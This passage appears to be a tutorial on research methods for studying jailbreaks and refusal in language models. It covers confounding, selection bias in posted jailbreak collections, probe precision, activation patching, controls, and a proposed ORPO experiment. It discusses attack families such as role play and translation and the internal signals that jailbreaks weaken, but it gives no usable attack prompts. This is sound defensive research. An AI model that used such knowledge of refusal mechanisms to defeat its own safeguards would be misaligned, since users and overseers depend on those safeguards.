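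### Confounding and matching

A confounder is a third variable, associated with both the suspected cause and the outcome, that creates or hides a link between them. Vandenbroucke and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe oral contraceptives less often to women with high blood pressure. A simple comparison of users and non-users could then suggest that contraceptives protect against heart disease.

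Wording can be a confounder in research on harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, taking each kind from a separate dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too.

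The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B had correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts, but it classified only 20.6% of these rewrites as harmless. When the team paraphrased the rewrites so that they no longer sounded like the harmful dataset, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

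The probe relied heavily on phrasing. The model may still represent harm, but a probe could do well on these data without using that representation. A harmfulness direction computed from two differently worded datasets has the same problem.

Matching means choosing comparison cases that have the same value of a suspected confounder. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) explain in *Causal Diagrams* that matching in a case-control study does not remove confounding and can introduce new bias, so the analysis must also adjust for the matched variable.

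Suppose a researcher takes 60 successful and 60 failed attempts from each of two attack methods and checks whether a feature is active.

| Method | Successes with the feature | Failures with the feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 54 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 3.0 |
| Translation | 30 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 3.0 |
| Both combined | 84 of 120 | 60 of 120 | 2.3 |

The odds ratio is 3 within each method, but combining the two methods lowers it to 2.3 even though the groups are perfectly matched. The researcher should therefore compare successes with failures within each method and then average the results. Matching also prevents the researcher from studying the matched variable. This sample has equal numbers of successes for both methods by design, so it can't show which method works better.

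Vandenbroucke and colleagues report that, because of such problems, methodologists advise against routine matching and often prefer to measure a variable and adjust for it. Matching is most useful when the groups would otherwise barely overlap. Billa's controlled concept families are an example, since the original families differed greatly in the number of prompts used to build each steering vector.

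### Overmatching and selection bias

Researchers can also match on too much. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhea in Kenya, describes overmatching as matching on a variable so closely tied to the exposure that nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure. Suppose a researcher studying whether longer prompts are more likely to jailbreak a model matches attempts by template. Prompts built from one template have nearly the same length, so the matched sets contain almost no information about the effect of length.

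Matching on a step in the causal chain is worse. In vitro fertilization raises the risk of death around birth partly because it leads to more twins and triplets. A study that matched on the number of babies would therefore underestimate this increase, and no later analysis could correct the error. Similarly, suppose role play works by weakening the model's harmfulness signal. If researchers matched role-play prompts to plain prompts with equally strong signals, role play would appear to have no effect.

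Selection bias occurs when the way cases enter a sample distorts the comparison. One common form involves a collider, which *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines as a variable influenced by two others. If the suspected cause and the outcome both affect whether a case enters the sample, the two can appear related when they are not.

Public collections of jailbreaks could easily have this problem. Suppose people try 500 role-play prompts and 500 other prompts, and 10% of each group succeed. They post every success online. They also post 20% of the failed role-play prompts, because these are entertaining, but only 2% of the other failures.

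| | Successes posted | Failures posted | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Other prompts | 50 | 9 | 85% |

Role play now looks much less effective than the alternatives, even though it works just as often. A researcher can avoid this distortion by generating the attempts and keeping all of them, as Kirch and colleagues did.

Filtering responses after an intervention can cause the same bias. If steering makes many responses incoherent and the researcher discards them, the remaining responses may come mostly from prompts on which steering had little effect. Researchers can make this bias visible by reporting the share of responses discarded from each group.

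### Finding a difference and predicting new cases

A search through thousands of features will find some that differ by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, testing 100,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level would produce about 5,000 significant results.

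The simplest protection is to search for a difference in one part of the data and measure it in another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* to find the prompts on which a model failed most often. They chose the prompts using half of the model's responses and scored them on the other half, so failures that occurred by chance in the first half did not inflate the scores.

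Predictions must also allow for how rare success is. Kirch and colleagues' probes were around 80% accurate on balanced data, but the median attack method succeeded on only 4% of requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1. Suppose a probe has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of successful attempts) and 80% specificity (it clears 80% of failed ones). Among 1,000 new attempts with a 4% success rate, the expected results are:

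| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Failed attempts | 192 | 768 | 960 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

The probe's precision, the share of flagged attempts that really succeed, is 32 ÷ 224, or about 14%. On balanced data it would be 80%. The general formula is

precision = (sensitivity × a) ÷ [sensitivity × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a)],

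where *a* is the attack success rate. On Ministral, where the median method succeeded on 26% of requests, the same probe would have a precision of 58%. At a 4% rate, it would need a specificity of about 97% for even half of its alarms to be correct.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The probe classifies about 80% of the 1,000 attempts correctly, but a useless probe that always predicted failure would classify about 96% correctly. Researchers should therefore report precision and sensitivity at a realistic success rate.

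Despite the probe's low precision, an attempt it flags is 3.6 times as likely to succeed as an average one. That could be enough to decide which prompts to study first.

### What activation patching can establish

The last step is to intervene, often with activation patching. Copying an activation from a refused run into a jailbroken one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether the activation being replaced was necessary for refusal.

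Heimersheim and Nanda show how either test can miss important components. Suppose components A and B both affect refusal, and the researcher patches them one at a time.

| How A and B work | Refused → jailbroken | Jailbroken → refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal requires both | Refusal does not return, so the test misses both | Refusal stops, so the test finds both |
| Either one is enough | Refusal returns, so the test finds both | Refusal continues, so the test misses both |

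The second row describes a backup pathway. Some attention heads do little until another head stops working, then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching one head would then reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution, and a researcher might dismiss the head as unimportant.

Patching two components at once can reveal interactions that single patches miss. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyzed pairs of components in three models. In 171 of 185 runs, a predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both components together.

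Measuring components separately can be reliable in some cases. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, researchers found that changing one attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of that effect's typical size. They consider the result exploratory, but the same test could show whether two components linked to refusal act independently.

A patch may also appear to work because it damages the model. Researchers often measure the difference between the scores of two answers, and damage that makes all answers about equally likely will narrow that difference. Similarly, a patch that garbles the output can stop a jailbreak without restoring refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each answer's score separately and using several measures. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way of corrupting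 the prompt could change which components seemed to matter.

Even a clean result applies only to the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to distinguish three kinds of claim:

- An association means that activations predict whether the model refuses.
- An intervention result means that changing the activations changes how often it refuses on the tested prompts.
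- A counterfactual claim concerns one particular jailbreak, and what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it.

None of these establishes that a component is the only refusal mechanism, because other components might be able to do the same job. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They also set a stricter standard for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda do, requiring a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when a component changes. Testing both directions is a practical step toward that standard, but most jailbreak studies have not yet done it.

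### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Tests of general ability, coherence and harmless requests | Counting a collapsed model as safe or unlearned |
| Random directions or edits of the same size | Crediting a specific change with an effect that any disturbance would have |
| Repeated training seeds | Mistaking variation between runs for an effect of the method |
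| Held-out families of attacks or concepts | Mistaking recognition of familiar examples for a general predictor |
| Leaving out the researchers' own method | Mistaking a label for that method for a general predictor |

A single test for collapse is rarely enough. Kirch and colleagues required at least 90% of responses to be coherent, which roughly meant that they contained normal sentences with a subject and a verb. A model that refused every request in good English would pass this test, so the table includes harmless requests.

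Random directions are a useful control for steering. In one setting in *Genesis Steering* (2026), five vectors labeled as random draws had success rates of 67% to 76%, while a random direction had a rate of 0%. But a single random direction could be unusually weak or strong. Kadu and colleagues used 200 random directions in each run, and some had scores close to their threshold of ten. They therefore also checked whether the predicted interaction beat 95% of the random directions, which it did in 180 of 185 runs.

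Vectors for unrelated concepts are a harder test than random vectors because they more closely resemble ordinary model activity. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) used vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, to study how steering can interfere with safety training. If such a vector changes refusal as much as a refusal vector does, the effect is not specific to the refusal vector.

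Repeating the training shows how much results vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings, and the model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about reasoning rather than safety, the variation from training was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

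Repeated runs can support a result as well as undermine it. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety-training methods, using three seeds for each. The main safety differences were at least ten times the variation between seeds. The differences in compliance with harmless requests and in instruction following were not clearly larger than that variation, and the researchers treated them as noise.

Held-out families matter because new prompts from a familiar source can be too easy. Wang and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on such prompts, but they recognized at most 43.4% of the harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets, and in one case none. Researchers who propose a new predictor should also test it with their own method left out of the comparison, as Chen and colleagues did for their alignment gap. If that method works well and is very different from the others, a predictor could score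 highly just by identifying it.

### Why successive commercial models make weak comparisons

When a famous jailbreak stops working on a company's new model, comparing that model with its predecessor usually won't show why. The new version may differ in its pretraining data, size, safety training, system prompt and output filters all at once. Any of these changes could be responsible, and outsiders usually can't find out which were made.

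A new pretraining run can change which jailbreaks work even if nothing else changes. Chang and colleagues tested this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then measured how often each final model failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and compared the results prompt by prompt.

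| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and data | 0.779 |

The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. So if last year's best jailbreak no longer works best on a new model, the company may not have done anything to stop it.

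The overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). Larger commercial models may vary less between runs, and some successive versions share a pretraining run. Still, outsiders would need to know whether either applies before attributing a change to safety training.

### A worked design

Nguyen and colleagues found that ORPO resisted jailbreaks better than supervised fine-tuning, but they trained the two on different data. A researcher could run a cleaner test by using the same prompts and answers in the same order and changing only λ, the weight of ORPO's penalty on rejected answers. Setting λ to 0 leaves only supervised fine-tuning.

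The hypothesis is that the penalty makes jailbreaks fail by preserving the harmfulness signal at the last token before the reply. Cao and colleagues linked that signal to refusal but did not test whether it caused refusal.

The researcher starts with three base models that share their pretraining data but have different pretraining seeds. The researcher then safety-trains each base model with λ = 0 and, separately, with one positive value of λ, using five seeds for each value. That gives 30 models in 15 pairs. If attack success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the researcher can use the 15 pairs to estimate the average difference to within about 4 points.

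The prompts combine 300 harmful requests with ten attack methods. A second set uses harmless versions of the same requests, with the wording otherwise unchanged, so that the effects of phrasing aren't mistaken for the effects of harm. The researcher develops the analysis on 200 requests and seven methods. The final test uses the other 100 requests and three methods. The three methods come from different attack families than the first seven.

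**Outcomes.** Each model answers every prompt 20 times. The main outcome is how often the judge labels a response to a harmful request as harmful. People who don't know the value of λ check a sample from each method and each version, because the judge's errors may differ between them. The researcher also measures refusals of harmless requests, coherence and general knowledge.

The penalty might just make the model refuse more requests of every kind. To check, the researcher saves several checkpoints during each training run and compares the two versions at checkpoints where both refuse harmless requests at the same rate. This comparison excludes any protection that comes from general caution, so the researcher should also report the difference without matching.

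Within each attack method, the researcher tests whether prompts that produce a weaker harmfulness signal inside the model succeed more often. The resulting predictor must then predict success on the held-out requests and methods, with successes and failures in their actual proportions.

The researcher next patches the signal in both directions, lowering it on each prompt in the models trained with the penalty and raising it in the models trained without the penalty, each time to its level in the paired model. Making the same changes along 200 random directions measures the effect of any disturbance of that size. The researcher also patches the signal on harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, to test whether a stronger signal increases refusals even when the request is harmless. Finally, the researcher changes the signal in several layers at once, which makes it less likely that a backup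 pathway will mask the effect.

Before training begins, the researcher writes down how to interpret the results. The advantage in the table is the reduction in attack success on the held-out prompts, at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The advantage is under 5 points | The penalty adds little beyond general caution, so there is no effect to explain |
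| The advantage is larger, but the signal is equally strong in both versions | The hypothesis is wrong |
| The signal is stronger with the penalty, but lowering it removes less than a quarter of the advantage | The hypothesis is wrong, provided that changing several layers at once gives the same result |
| Lowering the signal removes a quarter to a half of the advantage | The signal may contribute, but the test is inconclusive |
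| Lowering the signal removes more than half of the advantage, and random changes do not | The evidence supports the hypothesis for these models and attacks |
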